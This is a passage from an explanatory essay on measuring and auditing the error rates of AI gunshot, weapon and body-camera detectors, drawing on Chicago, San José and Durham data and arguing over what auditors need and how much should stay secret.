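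The 9.1% figure is a minimum for the positive predictive value, because a shot may leave no casing, victim or witness. The audit cites research from Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shootings led to a 911 call. Many of the other alerts may therefore have been real gunfire, but nobody can tell how many. The company, now called SoundThinking, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the office had audited the police's use of the tool rather than its efficacy, and had done so with incomplete data. That is a fair description of the audit, but it also means that a city could pay for the system for years without learning how accurate it was.

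Poor records made the audit harder. One alert in six had no recorded outcome. In about 80% of the stop reports that investigators matched to alerts, officers had written only the last five digits of a ten-digit event number, so the investigators had to reconstruct the rest. The city's data also excluded the noises that the company's listeners had rejected, so the audit couldn't examine the threshold or the listeners' mistakes.

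The audit found an effect that an accuracy test would miss. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. In a sample of 72, many cited how often alerts occurred in the area rather than a particular alert. Officers were treating past alerts as a reason to suspect whoever was there, so an unknown number of false alarms were raising their estimate of the base rate. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a gunshot alert fired at a boy who had been setting off fireworks, and missed. The city switched off the sensors that September.

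### San José's pilot

Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reported that San José, California, appeared to be the only city that requires its police to disclose accuracy data for gunshot detectors. In the first months of a 2023 pilot with sensors from Flock Safety, police received 123 alerts, of which 50% were gunfire and 34% were false. After the company recalibrated the sensors in July, 81% of alerts were gunfire and 7% were false. The rest were undetermined.

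The City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) gives the threshold and the counts behind these percentages. At least three microphones had to detect a gunshot with 85% confidence, later raised to 90%. The table includes the few gunshots that police also learned of in another way, which the press figures leave out. The weekly rates are calculated from the dates.

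| Period in 2023 | Confirmed gunfire | False alarms | Undetermined | Confirmed per week | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February – 7 July | 67 | 42 | 20 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 8 July – 31 December | 115 | 9 | 17 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Confirmed shots rose by more than a quarter, although raising the threshold alone should have reduced the number of real shots detected. Either the recalibration also improved the sensors or there was more gunfire to detect. The city doesn't say when the threshold changed, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes. The timing of holidays may also have made the new setting look better, since the Fourth of July fireworks fell in the last week of the old one, although the later period included New Year's Eve.

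These counts capture only some of each type of error. The confirmation came from a police employee who listened to the same recording the software had scored, so both could make the same mistakes. The city didn't calculate a miss rate, but found that the system had failed to detect a shot fired directly beneath a detector. Most sounds below the threshold weren't stored, so nobody can check them for other missed shots.

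A city could estimate the hit rate from shots that it learns about independently. In San José, police also learned of ten of the 182 shots that the system detected in another way, such as a 911 call. If they had learned independently of ten more shots in range that the system missed, the estimated hit rate would be about 50%. The city didn't publish how many independently reported shots the system missed. The estimate would probably be too high, because loud shots are easier for both neighbours and microphones to hear. It also gets less reliable as people rely more on the sensors. In St. Louis, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed sensors, according to a study that the Chicago audit cites.

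Durham, North Carolina, compared sensor alerts with 911 calls during a one-year pilot. Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024) reported that police learned of 26% of the 282 confirmed shootings in the area only through the sensors, which also missed some. Of the 825 alerts without a matching 911 call, 91% led to no crime report. That is similar to Chicago's result and far from San José's 81%, but the cities used different tests. In Chicago and Durham, police had to find evidence at the scene, while in San José one person had to recognise a sound.

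### Video models as auditors

When an alarm ends in a confrontation, police body cameras often record it, but few people have time to watch the footage. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours. Software that described each recording would make it much easier to check what happened after an alarm.

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested whether current models are good enough, using 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times. It also had to transcribe the speech and label who was speaking. A second model, which the researchers had validated against human labels, judged whether the footage supported each event.

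The best system was a combination that used GPT-5 to sort the events. It had no support for 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. An investigator who relied on it could read that a man had resisted when he hadn't, or that he had said something an officer said. It scored 63 out of 100 for detecting events, a measure that counts both missed events and wrong ones. All the systems did worse on long, noisy or edited recordings.

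The sample is small and consists mainly of serious incidents that reached the news, so the results don't show how the models would perform on an ordinary night. The models may also have seen coverage of those incidents in training, which would inflate their scores. Two AI models proposed the reference events and people then corrected them, so events that both models overlooked could be missing. The annotators didn't record anyone's apparent race, sex or age, so the benchmark can't show whether errors fall more often on some groups. The tested models review footage after the event and don't trigger a response, but an audit that used one would add its errors to the detector's.

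The same paper describes KnifeHunter, a tool that identifies seized knives from photographs. British police use it, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

### Why a certificate expires

Even if a detector passes a good test before deployment, the certificate applies only to one version of the software, at one threshold, under the tested operating conditions, and all of these change.

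The scores of harmless people can shift when a system moves to a new place or season. San José noted that crowds, buildings and large vehicles muffle gunshots and shorten the range of its microphones. Winter coats and early darkness could similarly affect a camera. If harmless people's scores rise by half a standard deviation, a system certified at one false alarm per 100,000 people would produce about eight.

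A software update, like a moved camera, can push a detector's error rate past its limit. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of doing this unnoticed, there is a 46% chance that at least one does so within a year. Even an update that improves the detector can have this effect if the old threshold stays in place.

Operators also change the setting, often after something goes wrong. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of overstating what they detect. According to the complaint, one school adjusted its scanners to catch more after a student got a knife past them and stabbed someone, and false alarms then increased. Vendors call this raising the "sensitivity", though it only lowers the threshold. British police chiefs raised their face-matching threshold and lowered it again within about a month, as described earlier. No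 one was required to repeat a test in either case.

Attackers can deliberately adapt to a detector's weaknesses. If a detector catches 95% of threats in nine conditions and 20% in a tenth, its average across the ten is 87.5%, but its hit rate is only 20% against an attacker who has learned to exploit the weak condition. The hit rate can therefore fall below the certified rate even if neither the software nor the surroundings have changed. Pentagon policy calls for testers to consider adaptive adversaries, but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of.

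### What an auditor would need

Monitoring the false-alarm rate after deployment takes far less data than certifying it beforehand. A camera network that sees 10,000 harmless people a day should produce about three false alarms a month at a rate of one in 100,000. If the rate rose eightfold, it would produce about 24. An auditor who investigated whenever a month had eight or more false alarms would almost never miss such a rise, and would investigate needlessly in only about 1% of months at the original rate. This works only if someone determines whether each alarm was false and records the result.

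Cities and armies could give an auditor the following:

- the threshold in force at every moment, who changed it and why, and the software version
- the score of everything the system considered, including what fell below the threshold
- each reviewer's decision, what the reviewer saw, and what officers or troops found afterwards
- enough labelled cases to calculate both error rates for each group
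- a duty to retest after an update, a change of threshold or a move to new conditions, with the old setting or a human decision in force until the results are in

Scores below the threshold are the data that existing systems are most likely to discard, but auditors need them to calculate what a different threshold would have done. Even with these scores, a random sample of ignored cases would almost never contain a missed gun, because guns are so rare. Auditors can instead sample the cases just below the threshold, where misses are most common, and stage covert tests. In 2015 a leaked result showed that undercover US government testers had got weapons or fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, though the airports were using certified machines. A school that ran such a test with a replica pistol would have to warn the police first, because someone could otherwise be shot.

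Keeping footage of harmless people intrudes on their privacy, and so does labelling their apparent race. A school could keep every score and time for a year, delete nearly all the images within days, and label only a small random sample for group comparisons. Armies have less reason than schools to worry about storage, but more reason to worry about capture, since an enemy could learn from a turret's log where it was and what it could see.

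### The case for secrecy

Governments have a good reason to keep some of this information secret. Someone who knew that a detector missed most pistols in poor light could attack in poor light. The TSA classifies the detection rates its baggage scanners must meet for that reason, and armies give the same reason for secrecy about their weapons. Companies add that published test data would help competitors, and that a percentage without context can mislead buyers, as it would if they compared San José's figure with Chicago's.

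The argument for withholding error figures is strongest for misses under particular conditions. It's weaker for false alarms, because the people who suffer them are harmless and can't use the figures to escape detection. A published false-alarm rate reveals roughly where the threshold lies among the scores of harmless cases, but not what an armed person would have to do to score below it. San José published its 90% threshold and its false alarms, and neither figure would help anyone keep a gunshot from being detected.

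Attackers can also learn about a detector in other ways, such as watching what sets it off, so secrecy leaves the public knowing less than a determined attacker does. Secrecy also protects poor detectors at least as well as good ones, which is one reason the leak about airport screeners mattered. Similarly, because the Home Office keeps its face-matching threshold secret, people can't tell how large the racial gap is in practice.

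Commercial secrecy deserves less weight than military secrecy here. A buyer can make disclosure a condition of the contract and reject vendors that refuse. An auditor can measure error rates without the source code, given the scores, the outcomes and the right to run tests.

For military systems, a cleared inspector outside the chain of command could have full access and publish the false-alarm counts, the dates of threshold changes and whether the retests took place, while keeping the system's weaknesses classified. Auditors for the US Congress already examine the TSA's classified standards on roughly these terms. An inspector of an autonomous turret would also need the power, which auditors usually lack, to order the system back to human approval until it passes.
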